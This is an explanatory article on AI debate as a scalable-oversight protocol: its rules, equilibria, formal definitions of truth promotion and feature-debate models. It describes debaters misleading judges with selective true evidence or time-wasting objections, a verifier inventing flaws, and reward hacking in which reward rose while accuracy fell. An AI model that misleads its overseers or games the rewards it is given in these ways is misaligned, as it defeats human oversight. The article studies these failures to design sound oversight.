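# When a Judge's Preference in AI Debate Implies the Truth

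## How AI debate works and what its verdict is used for

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which seeks ways to give accurate feedback to AI systems when supervising their work requires more skill or time than people have. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes debate as the field's leading protocol.

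### Work that the supervisor cannot check

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding good outputs, so someone or something has to tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can do this for some tasks, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running a test suite on code. Other tasks require judgment, which has limits. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and the system can learn by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly jointed robot. In the hardest cases, a person cannot tell whether even the finished work is good.

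Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a current example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and produces a paper and a codebase. Along the way, the agent makes many choices that have more than one plausible option, and it is expected to meet some requirements that nobody wrote down. For instance, it should not compute hundreds of statistics on subpopulations and then build the paper around the most surprising one. If it did, an expert who read only the paper would see one statistic and a sensible analysis of it.

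*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if human raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training a model on their ratings teaches it to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate is meant to fix this by adding a second AI system, as capable as the first, that is rewarded for finding flaws in the first system's output and showing them to the judge.

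### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the question, the answers and the statements) and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own win as probable as possible.

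Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing". However, the rules provide neither the correct answer nor a way to check the verdict against it. The debaters' reward depends only on the judge's decision.

AI debate differs from a school debating contest in two ways. First, nobody assigns the sides. A debater who thinks the opponent has given the right answer can give the same answer, so the rules don't reward defending a falsehood as such. The proposers wanted this because they did not want to train systems explicitly to deceive. Second, a debater has to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are, whereas a contestant in a human competition loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. This allows debates to be short, though it may seem unfair to the side with many good arguments.

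### Why one line of argument can stand for many

In an example from the 2018 paper, two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped here. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now prefers Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge prefers Bali again. The debate continues until one debater sees no statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

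The judge's feeling of certainty doesn't determine when the debate stops, because a judge can feel certain while missing a relevant fact. After the two opening answers, the judge might have felt sure of Bali because they had forgotten about the passport, then switched to being sure of Alaska after the next statement because they had never heard of the expedited service.

This exchange leaves out much that a helpful friend would mention, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. But in the debate game, Alice should lose if she drops Alaska at the third statement and proposes Hawaii instead, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

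The full reason for the right answer is a tree of statements. Each statement has many possible replies, each of those has its own replies, and whether a statement holds up depends on everything beneath it. If a debate has five statements and each could be any one of ten, there are 100,000 possible debates, more than any judge could read. A single debate follows one path through the tree. That path is informative because each debater picks the statement that is hardest to answer at every turn. If Alice's best objection to Bali fails, her weaker objections would have failed too, so the judge doesn't need to hear them.

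Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, so a novice cannot assess it just by looking at the board. But the novice can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score, and the result is evidence about the earlier moves. They proved that, with perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, debate can settle questions far harder than any the judge could check alone.

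All of this depends on how strong the players are. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, Alaska would have won on a path that misrepresents the tree, and the judge could not have known this from the transcript.

### Self-play and equilibrium

The proposal is to train players of that strength through self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs. A model plays the game against a copy of itself, training reinforces whatever won, and the improved model plays again, so each side's progress gives the other a harder opponent. Training against a fixed opponent would not work. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, Geoffrey Irving said that a Go model trained this way learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a better one.

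Successful self-play moves towards an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. In the holiday question, suppose that the judge can correctly rank any two destinations and that each debater names one. If Alice opens with the second-best destination, Bob names the best and wins. Alice would have done better to open with the best, so opening with the second-best can't be part of an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that, in debates generally, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium.

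Equilibrium matters because training rewards good play and so tends to push debaters towards it. More training should therefore help if honest play wins at equilibrium, and make matters worse if a dishonest strategy does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for a debate protocol for this reason. When both debaters play their best responses, no dishonest answer may earn a higher reward than an honest one, and this must remain true for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach the equilibrium. Even then, training might not reach it. The 2018 paper describes a cycle in which both debaters become honest and, without practice, lose the skill of exposing lies, so that whichever one starts lying again wins.

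### Rival answers, or an answer and a critic

Researchers have built the game in two main forms. In one, which stays close to the holiday example, two debaters defend rival answers. Michael and colleagues used this form for questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, which the experimenters assigned to the debaters at random. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, and then they and the judge took turns until the judge chose to stop. Assigning sides departs from the original rules because one debater must argue for a false answer. But it makes the result easy to score, since exactly one side is right and picking the winner amounts to answering the question.

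The other form has a generator, which produces an answer, and a critic, which attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied it to mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward). One model plays both the generator, Alice, and the critic, Bob, under different prompts. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and Bob writes a short critique of the solution. A weaker model, which stays unchanged throughout, reads the problem, the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In a longer version, Alice also writes a rebuttal before the vote.

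A verdict means something different in each debate layout. If the debaters defend rival answers, the judge compares those answers and can favour a wrong answer over a worse one. If a critic challenges a generator's answer, the judge accepts or rejects that answer, and a win for the critic doesn't show what the right answer is.

The critic's incentives also differ, because Bob receives 1 − *r* whatever the quality of the solution and so gains by persuading the judge to reject a correct one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt, and are content for Bob to lie so long as Alice's solution ends up correct. The hope in 2018, by contrast, was that both sides would be honest. In other designs, such as the one in *Debate Helps Weak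 Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic may agree or disagree with the proposed answer.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, have already used a closely related setup to train a strong mathematical model. They rewarded a proof generator with grades from a verifier, a model that lists the flaws it finds in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. They noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so they added another model to check whether the flaws were real. Li and colleagues call this debate-like training, but unlike a debater, the verifier earns its reward for grading accurately, not for defeating the generator.

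### Taking the opponent away

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent. The judge sees the same two answers but talks with a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of them. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy contained as much argument as a round of debate.

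Consultancy was meant as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which one unreliable expert addresses a person who cannot check the claims. It is a harsh test, because a real assistant may well be right more than half the time and nobody orders it to defend the wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also tested open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and a matching open debate, where one debater argues for the answer it would have given itself. These open versions are closer to practice and test how often the judge goes along with the AI system when it is mistaken.

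### What happens to the verdict

In the original proposal, the verdict is a training reward. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, one can stop after rule 2 and take the answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do the same, keeping Alice's first response at deployment and discarding Bob and any later turns. The debates serve only to train a model to give good answers without an opponent. People need not judge every debate. The 2018 paper suggests training a model to predict human verdicts, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to decide the debates while people design the rules and audit the results.

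The verdict can also serve as a decision. Someone runs a debate on a question and acts on the outcome, much as a court does. Most experiments have measured this use, because it requires no training. Kenton and colleagues (2024) explicitly treated the accuracy of such verdicts as a stand-in for how well they would work as a reward, which was what they wanted to know.

The stand-in is imperfect because a judge's errors do different damage when its verdicts are used to make decisions than when they are used to train debaters. If a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, about one decision in ten is wrong, and the errors have no further effect. But a debater in training adapts to the judge. Random errors largely cancel out over many debates, but if the judge consistently overrates a confident tone, for example, confident debaters win more often and training reinforces the tone. The judge may then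 be wrong far more often, even though it hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues saw this in 2026 in a model trained without a critic. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

### The claim underneath

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on one central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar needs a story that survives the opponent's best attack, while the opponent needs to find only one weak point. In the holiday example, Bob answered the passport objection in a single sentence. But this worked only because he knew about the expedited service, the point fit into a short statement, and the judge believed it. If Alice's objection had relied on forty pages of consular statistics, Bob might have been certain that it was wrong and still had nothing short and persuasive to say.

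"AI Safety via Debate" treats whether the claim holds in a particular setting as an empirical matter and calls for extensive testing before anyone trusts the method. Michael and colleagues write that, for the claim to hold, the most successful debating strategies must lead judges to good decisions rather than trick or confuse them or prolong the debate indefinitely. Irving is now more guarded. In the 2026 interview, he said that any hope of the true side having an advantage depends on finding a protocol that can handle false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

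A debate always produces a winner, and both uses of the verdict depend on that side having deserved to win, which the rules do not guarantee. The question is when winning a debate shows that the winner is right.

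## What it means for a preference to imply a higher score

Checking whether the winner of a debate deserved to win requires a standard that doesn't depend on the verdict. The target criterion is what the judge ought to assess, such as whether an answer is correct or how much a person would enjoy a recommended restaurant. The target score *s*(*q*, *a*) is the number that answer *a* to question *q* would get if someone applied the criterion without error. If a question has one right answer, that answer can score 1 and every other answer 0, while restaurant recommendations can also score anything in between.

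The judge reads a transcript with the question, two answers *a* and *b*, an argument *x* for *a*, and an argument *y* for *b*. It then prefers one answer without seeing either answer's target score. The comparison is faithful if the answer it prefers has the higher target score.

The most one could ask of a judge is that all its comparisons be faithful:

> For every question *q*, all answers *a* and *b*, and all arguments *x* and *y*: if the judge prefers *a* after reading (*q*, *a*, *b*, *x*, *y*), then *s*(*q*, *a*) > *s*(*q*, *b*).

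This condition is not a published definition. The closest published idea comes from reward modelling, in which developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a model that scores new answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model need not recover the true scores. It only has to rank answers in the same order as the true scores do, a property the paper calls order consistency, because its job is to identify the better answer. For example, a reward model that doubled every true score would work just as well as one that reproduced them.

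The condition for debate is harder to meet. A reward model always assigns the same number to a given answer, but a debate judge may prefer *a* after one exchange of arguments and *b* after another, even though neither answer's target score has changed.

### Why no realistic judge meets it

Suppose *a* has a higher score than *b* and the judge has to name a winner. The condition then requires the judge to pick *a* whatever *x* and *y* contain, even if the argument for *a* is gibberish and the argument for *b* is brilliant, or if neither side argues at all. A judge who can do this already knows which answer is better and doesn't need a debate. Debate is for judges whose verdict depends on what they read, and those judges can't satisfy the condition.

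Letting the judge abstain removes this contradiction, because the judge could then withhold a preference until an argument shows which answer has the higher score. Abstaining would also handle answers with equal scores, since the current condition doesn't allow the judge to prefer either one. But the judge would still have to resist every possible misleading argument.

Real judges are less steady than that. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the format where both debaters spoke at the same time, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters on each side and the arguments in both orders. About 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side, but no question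 got the same verdict all 24 times. These questions have no agreed right answer, so we can't tell which verdicts were mistakes. But if one side of a question had a higher target score, Haiku preferred the other side at least once.

Sun and colleagues set out the standard account of how such errors arise when people compare answers. Each person adds a personal bias to the true value of each answer and picks the larger sum:

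value(*a*) + bias(*a*) > value(*b*) + bias(*b*).

A person therefore prefers the worse answer whenever the difference in bias outweighs the difference in value. In the Bradley-Terry model, a common formula for turning pairwise choices into scores, the difference in bias varies at random from one person to the next. If the better answer's value is higher by *d*, the chance that someone prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 73% for *d* = 1 and 95% for *d* = 3. Individual errors cancel out across many people, so most of them prefer the better answer.

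In a debate, the bias also depends on the arguments, which the debaters choose in order to win, so the errors may not cancel out. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on which arguments the debaters will choose.

### Requiring it only when both sides play well

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this type. It applies only to what happens at equilibrium, not to poorly argued debates.

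In the model, a world *w* is drawn at random from a probability distribution π. Both debaters see *w* and the question, choose their answers at the same time, and then take turns arguing. The judge can run one experiment, a limited check on the world, before dividing the reward between them. The outcome *o* is the answer of the debater who receives the larger reward. A function τ measures how far an answer deviates from the truth, with τ = 0 for a perfect answer, so a lower τ corresponds to a higher target score. The debate error is the value of τ for the outcome.

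The definition has a tolerance ε ≥ 0. Let σ stand for any equilibrium strategy, *w* for any world that π allows, and *t* for any complete dialogue that σ can produce in *w*. A debate is

- **ε-truth promoting in *w*** if, for each σ, sup over *t* of τ(*q*, *o*(*t*, *w*), *w*) ≤ ε;
- **ε-truth promoting** if it is ε-truth promoting in every *w*;
- **ε-truth promoting in expectation** if, for each σ, the average of τ(*q*, *o*(*t*, *w*), *w*) is at most ε, where π determines how often each *w* occurs and σ determines how often each *t* occurs.

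When ε is 0, Kovařík and Carey call the debate simply "truth-promoting". "Sup" means the least upper bound, which here is in effect the largest error any of the dialogues can produce. The bound is necessary because debaters at equilibrium may choose their arguments partly at random, so one equilibrium can lead to many dialogues. The condition also covers every equilibrium, which matters because developers can't choose which one training reaches.

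The worst-case and average versions can differ greatly. Imagine 1,000 equally likely worlds and a debate that gives a perfect answer in 999 of them and a completely wrong one, with an error of 1, in the last. The average error is 0.001, but the worst-case error is 1. This debate may satisfy someone who wants a generally reliable assistant, but it may not satisfy someone who will use it to decide whether a reactor is safe to start.

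Truth promotion also differs from faithful comparison because it requires the winning answer to be good, not just better than its rival. Suppose that the right answer is 100, and that one debater says 150 and the other 190. A judge who prefers 150 has compared the answers faithfully, but the winning answer is still off by 50. The two requirements coincide when debaters can choose their own answers, because a debater who said 100 would beat both 150 and 190.

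### A worked example

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and a different debater defends each. A's defender can argue plainly or use part of its limited space to rebut the trick it expects. B's defender can argue plainly or mislead. The table gives invented probabilities that the judge picks A.

| | B argues plainly | B misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **A argues plainly** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **A prepares a rebuttal** | 0.7 | 0.6 |

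B's defender wants the number to be low. Misleading lowers it in both rows, from 0.8 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.6, so B's defender will mislead. Expecting this, A's defender compares the two numbers in the right-hand column and prepares a rebuttal, because 0.6 is better than 0.3. Neither side can now gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is the equilibrium. Its payoff of 0.6 is the value of the game, the result that each side can secure however the other plays.

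This judge fails the strongest requirement because it prefers B, the worse answer, 70% of the time when A's defender argues plainly and B's misleads. But the judge favours A at equilibrium, because a competent defender of A will rebut the misleading argument.

Now suppose the debaters can choose their answers, as they could in the original game. Kovařík and Carey show that this choice can be analysed separately by treating the value of each argument as the payoff for the answers that lead to it. Against an opponent who answers A, a debater wins half the time by also answering A and 40% of the time by answering B. Against an opponent who answers B, it wins 60% of the time with A and half the time with B. A is the better choice in both cases, so even this small advantage for the truth is enough to make both debaters give the right answer, and the outcome is always correct.

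If the bottom-right number were 0.4 instead of 0.6 and the other three stayed the same, A's defender would still prepare a rebuttal, since 0.4 is better than 0.3, but would lose more often than not. Debaters who could choose their answers would then both choose B, and the outcome would always be wrong. An experimenter who tested this judge with debaters who had not learned to mislead would not detect the problem, because the judge would pick A 70% or 80% of the time whether the bottom-right number was 0.4 or 0.6.

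When people use the verdict itself as a decision and one debater has to defend B, a value of 0.6 means that a single verdict is wrong 40% of the time, even though both debaters are playing perfectly. Whether more verdicts would help depends on the source of the errors. If the judge wavers, picking A in about 60 of 100 readings of the same transcript, the majority of 25 independent readings would be right about 85% of the time. If the judge is consistent on each question but right on only 60% of questions like this one, another reading would produce the same verdict. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026, reduces the wavering but doesn't correct consistent mistakes.

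### An argument that survives every reply

One can also define a good judge without mentioning equilibrium, by requiring that the true side have an argument that wins against any reply. Irving and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to show how much a debate could settle in principle. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define what it means for a judge to represent the truth.

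They model the judge as a verifier, a fixed rule *v* that reads a question *x* and a debate and returns one of two labels, 0 or 1. A function *h*, which they call a hypothesis, gives a label for every question. The debate has *n* rounds. In each round, a Proposer makes an argument *p* and a Responder makes an argument *r*, both from a finite set C. The verifier *v* validates *h* through debate of length *n* if, for all *x*, there exists a unique label *y* such that

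∃*p*¹ ∀*r*¹ ∃*p*² ∀*r*² … ∃*pⁿ* ∀*rⁿ*: *v*(*x*, *p*¹, *r*¹, *p*², *r*², …, *pⁿ*, *rⁿ*) = *y*,

and *h*(*x*) = *y* for this *y*. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all", and every *p* and *r* ranges over C. In words, the Proposer has an opening argument such that, whatever the Responder replies, the Proposer has a next argument such that, whatever the Responder replies, and so on until the verifier returns *y*. The word "unique" rules out a verifier that a skilled Proposer could lead to either label.

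Lechner and colleagues give a small example with one question and one round. If the correct label is 1, the verifier behaves like this:

| | Responder replies 0 | Responder replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer uses the strong argument** | 1 | 1 |
| **Proposer uses the weak argument** | 0 | 1 |

The strong argument guarantees the correct label, 1, and no argument guarantees 0, so the verifier validates the correct label. But after the weak argument, the verifier repeats the Responder's reply. A Proposer who correctly claims 1 with the weak argument therefore loses if the Responder replies 0, and one who falsely claims 0 with it wins if the Responder carelessly replies 0. So a verifier can validate the truth and still return false verdicts. The definition guarantees only that a winning argument for the truth exists. The rest of the paper addresses whether debaters can learn to find it.

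The judge in the worked example doesn't validate anything, because its verdicts are partly random and no argument can guarantee one. Suppose its errors came from wavering between readings, and the verdict were decided by the majority of a very large number of readings. A's 60% chance would become a near-certain win, and the rebuttal would secure the verdict for A against both of B's strategies. If A's chance were 40% instead, B would secure the verdict by misleading.

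### Tolerances, averages and probabilities

Kovařík and Carey apply their tolerance to the error of the winning answer. One could instead apply it to the comparison, requiring only that if the judge prefers *a*, then *s*(*q*, *a*) ≥ *s*(*q*, *b*) − ε. This version, which is not a published definition either, allows a judge to confuse two nearly equal restaurants. But when a question has a right and a wrong answer, scored 1 and 0, the wrong answer scores a full point lower, so any ε below 1 rules out choosing it. The same is true of worst-case truth promotion. For such questions, a useful allowance for error has to include a limit on how often the judge may be wrong.

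One option is to allow errors on a small share of questions. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) count a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering debater answers almost all questions correctly. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the debater in their own protocol has a probability above 1 − 5ε of correctly answering a question drawn at random from the training distribution. With ε = 0.01, the debater answers more than 95% of questions correctly. The errors could be scattered across unrelated questions or concentrated in the subject where they do the most harm.

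The theorem shows that the rewards encourage the debater to answer correctly across the whole distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict in any particular debate is correct. This makes it well suited to training but poorly suited to settling a single question.

Another option is to require a high probability of success on each question separately. In the protocol that Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, Alice defends a claim and Bob looks for a flaw. An honest Alice can always win if the claim is correct, and Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the prescribed procedure if it is incorrect. Repeating the debate helps because the uncertainty comes from Bob's random choice of which part of Alice's argument to examine. Repetition would not correct a consistent blind spot in a judge. In one example from Li and colleagues, a single attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of exposing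 a false claim, and sixteen independent attempts would expose it 99% of the time.

The protocols also differ in how much an honest player has to know about its opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who holds her to a low average reward, but the right Bob may depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues proved the stronger guarantee that a single Bob can beat every dishonest Alice. They expect this to make training more stable, since Bob doesn't have to keep adapting to Alice's strategy.

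*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) limits two errors that a judge can make in a debate about a single claim or answer. The completeness error α limits the chance that the judge rejects a true claim when its defender is honest, and the soundness error β limits the chance that the judge accepts a false claim when its opponent is honest. Both limits must hold for every claim, whatever the dishonest side does within a fixed amount of computation.

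A judge can have high accuracy and still have a very bad β. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that the two errors also harm training in different ways. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward the model had earned.

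### Answers, arguments and debaters

All these definitions treat the verdict as a choice between answers or a ruling on one. But a judge can also respond to the arguments in the transcript, or to what it reveals about the debaters' ability.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether 91 is prime. Alice says it isn't, because 3 divides it. Bob says it is, and points out that dividing 91 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. Alice has the right answer, since 91 is 7 × 13. But Bob has the better argument and comes across as more careful, because what he said about 3 is true and what Alice said is false. Which debater a judge should pick therefore depends on whether the judge is comparing their answers or their arguments.

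A judge who can't factor 91 has only the arguments to go on, and how much the judge can infer from them depends on how well Alice debates. If she is mediocre, her mistake is only weak evidence that 91 is prime. But if she would always name a real factor when one exists, her failure to name one is strong evidence that Bob is right. Definitions of a good debate therefore rely heavily on optimal play. A strong Alice would have said "7 × 13", so the better answer would also have had the better argument.

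Researchers instruct judges differently on this point. Kenton and colleagues told theirs to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. Under this rule, a critic who finds a real flaw in the reasoning should still lose if the answer is right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its judge to analyse the logical validity of each argument and to base its decision solely on the arguments in the debate. A judge who followed these instructions would be correct to pick Bob. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could punish a debater whose opponent exposed it as misleading, even if this left the original question unanswered.

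None of these instructions is wrong in itself. Punishing Alice for her false claim about 3 may well teach her to find the factor 7 next time. The judge has made no mistake, but the resulting verdict is not evidence that 91 is prime, and recording it as the answer would be a mistake. If the reasoning matters in its own right, the target score should depend on the argument as well as the answer.

Carro and colleagues found signs that debaters can win more often with arguments that aren't better. All four of their models won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question, it tended to rate those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. This evidence is suggestive at best, because one model, Haiku, picked the winners and another rated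 the arguments. Haiku may also have started out with the same opinions as the debaters, in which case they won by agreeing with it. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts.

Skill is easier to separate from the answers, because experimenters can control who debates whom. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does this with two measures. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over matches in which both debaters argue both sides. Swapping sides cancels any advantage from having the easier answer, so a win rate above 0.5 indicates that the debater is more persuasive than its opponent. Win rate is calculated without using the correct answer. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer when two identical copies of a debater face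 each other, so that their skill cancels out.

A judge can be accurate when debaters are equally skilled but no better than chance when they aren't. For example, a judge might be right in 80% of debates between identical copies but always side with the stronger debater when there is one. If the experimenters assign sides at random, the stronger debater has the right answer half the time, so the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. Kovařík and Carey expected a milder form of this, with stronger debaters sometimes winning from the weaker side, as strong Go players do. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, GPT-o3 won more than 70% of the time although it argued both sides of every question, so its advantage can't have come from the answers it defended.

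## Debates in which only true evidence can be shown

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to show. So even a perfectly enforced ban on lying would not make every comparison faithful.

Experimenters have often restricted debaters to true evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes early tests on reading comprehension in which the judge could see only short, verified quotes the debaters had picked from the text. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has two language models argue about detective stories, each accusing a different suspect. Both models know the whole story, and neither may invent facts or bring in outside ones. But each presents preselected facts that favour its own side. Rebuttals may not add new evidence, so a fact that neither side raises before the rebuttals never enters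 the debate.

Each of these statements would pass a fact-check. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent exposes it, but to expose a one-sided selection, the opponent has to show what it left out, which uses up some of the few statements a debater gets.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey built a simple model of this problem, called feature debate, inspired by a game in the 2018 paper. In that game, the debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit and the judge has to work out which digit it is.

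In feature debate, a world *w* is an infinite list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, …, each a number from 0 to 1. The true answer to a question is *f*(*w*), where *f* is a function of these features with values from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. An answer *a* has an error of |*f*(*w*) − *a*|.

Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers, a coin toss decides who speaks first, and they take turns until each has made *N* statements. Each statement reveals the value of one new feature. The model leaves out lies because if a debater gave a false value, its opponent could point this out, and the judge, who can check one feature per debate, could check that one and penalise the liar.

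The judge knows in advance how likely each world is. After all 2*N* statements, it takes the average of *f* over every world that fits the revealed features, weighted by probability. This average is its final belief, *f̂*. The first debater's reward is

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and the second debater's is the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief therefore wins.

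The judge never makes arithmetic errors, but it ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. If a debater arguing that last month was sunny names three sunny days, this judge reasons as though the days had been picked at random.

### What the debaters aim for

When the two answers differ, one debater wants *f̂* to be high and the other wants it to be low. Speaking second is never a disadvantage, since that debater can respond to everything its opponent has revealed. Perfect play therefore leads to one of two final beliefs, depending on the coin toss:

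- *low* = max min … max min *f̂*, if the debater who wants a low belief speaks second;
- *high* = min max … min max *f̂*, if the debater who wants a high belief speaks second.

Each "max" or "min" stands for one statement, chosen to make the final belief as high or as low as possible.

Kovařík and Carey proved that the optimal answers are exactly those between *low* and *high*. Averaged over the coin toss, a debater's reward depends only on how much closer its answer is to this interval than its opponent's. Debaters therefore try to predict what the judge will believe at the end, and the true answer *f*(*w*) may lie outside the interval. An optimal answer can be wrong by as much as the distance from *f*(*w*) to the interval's farther end.

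If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, both ends match the truth. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features, whatever its opponent does, and the judge then knows the answer. The debate is therefore truth-promoting in the sense defined earlier.

This guarantee does not extend to questions that depend on *N* + 1 features, for which the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible. For some of these questions, the average error is ½, which is no better than always answering "½" to a yes-or-no question.

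### When the truth takes longer to show

Suppose a machine is safe to start only if five parts all work. Each part has a feature that is 1 if the part works and 0 if it doesn't, and the judge initially considers both values equally likely. In fact all five parts work, so the right answer is 1. Each debater may make three statements.

The judge starts with a belief of 1/32 that the machine is safe. The honest debater reveals three working parts, and each one doubles that belief. The other debater has no broken part to reveal, so it uses its statements to describe irrelevant features such as the colour of the casing. The debate ends with two parts unexamined and the judge's belief at 1/4, although the correct belief is 1.

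If the debaters had answered 1 and 0, the wrong answer, 0, would have won, because the judge's belief of 1/4 is closer to 0 than to 1. If they could have chosen any number, both would have answered 1/4. A fourth statement would have raised the belief to 1/2, and a fifth would have raised it to 1.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. If one part had been broken, a single statement would have proved the machine unsafe, whatever the other side revealed. This judge therefore never approves an unsafe machine, but it rejects some safe ones. These rejections may be tolerable for a reactor, but if the judge's verdicts were used as a training reward, they would teach a model not to give correct answers that take a long time to prove.

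The error grows if working parts are rare. If only one part in a hundred worked, a judge that had seen four of the five working would still put the chance that the machine was safe at 1%. Kovařík and Carey reach an error of 1 by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and asking whether all are exactly 1. The judge gives an unseen feature no chance of being exactly 1, so it puts the probability that they are all 1 at 0 until it has seen every relevant feature.

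### When every statement could change the answer

Now suppose the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at ½ until it has seen every feature. A debater with *N* statements can't reveal all *N* + 1 features alone, and its opponent can refuse to help. Both debaters therefore answer ½, which is wrong by ½ in every world.

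A judge who expects most features to be 0 behaves differently, and can confidently reverse its view each time a debater reveals a 1. Suppose there are ten relevant features, the judge gives each a 1% chance of being 1, and all ten are in fact 1. The judge starts with a 9% belief that the number of 1s is odd. Revealing one feature raises that belief to 92%, because the judge expects the remaining features to be 0. Revealing a second lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%.

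In this debate, whoever speaks last can reveal another 1 to reverse the judge's view or name an irrelevant feature to preserve it. When each debater makes three statements, the last speaker can choose whether the judge's belief ends above 91% or below 10%. Kovařík and Carey call such debates unstable.

### When a true objection wastes time

A debater can also present a true but misleading fact to force its opponent to use up statements on a reply. Suppose the honest debater argues that a bridge is safe, and its opponent points out that an inspector found a crack last year. Builders have since repaired the crack, but the judge doesn't know that. The judge's confidence that the bridge is safe drops and doesn't recover until the honest debater shows the repair record.

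Kovařík and Carey represent this with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. They multiply the original function *f* by a second function, *S*(*x*, *y*), which equals 0 if the problem *x* is present and the fix *y* is not, and 1 otherwise. The problem is so improbable that *S* makes no difference to the judge's initial belief. But once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the belief drops to 0 and stays there until the honest debater reveals the fix.

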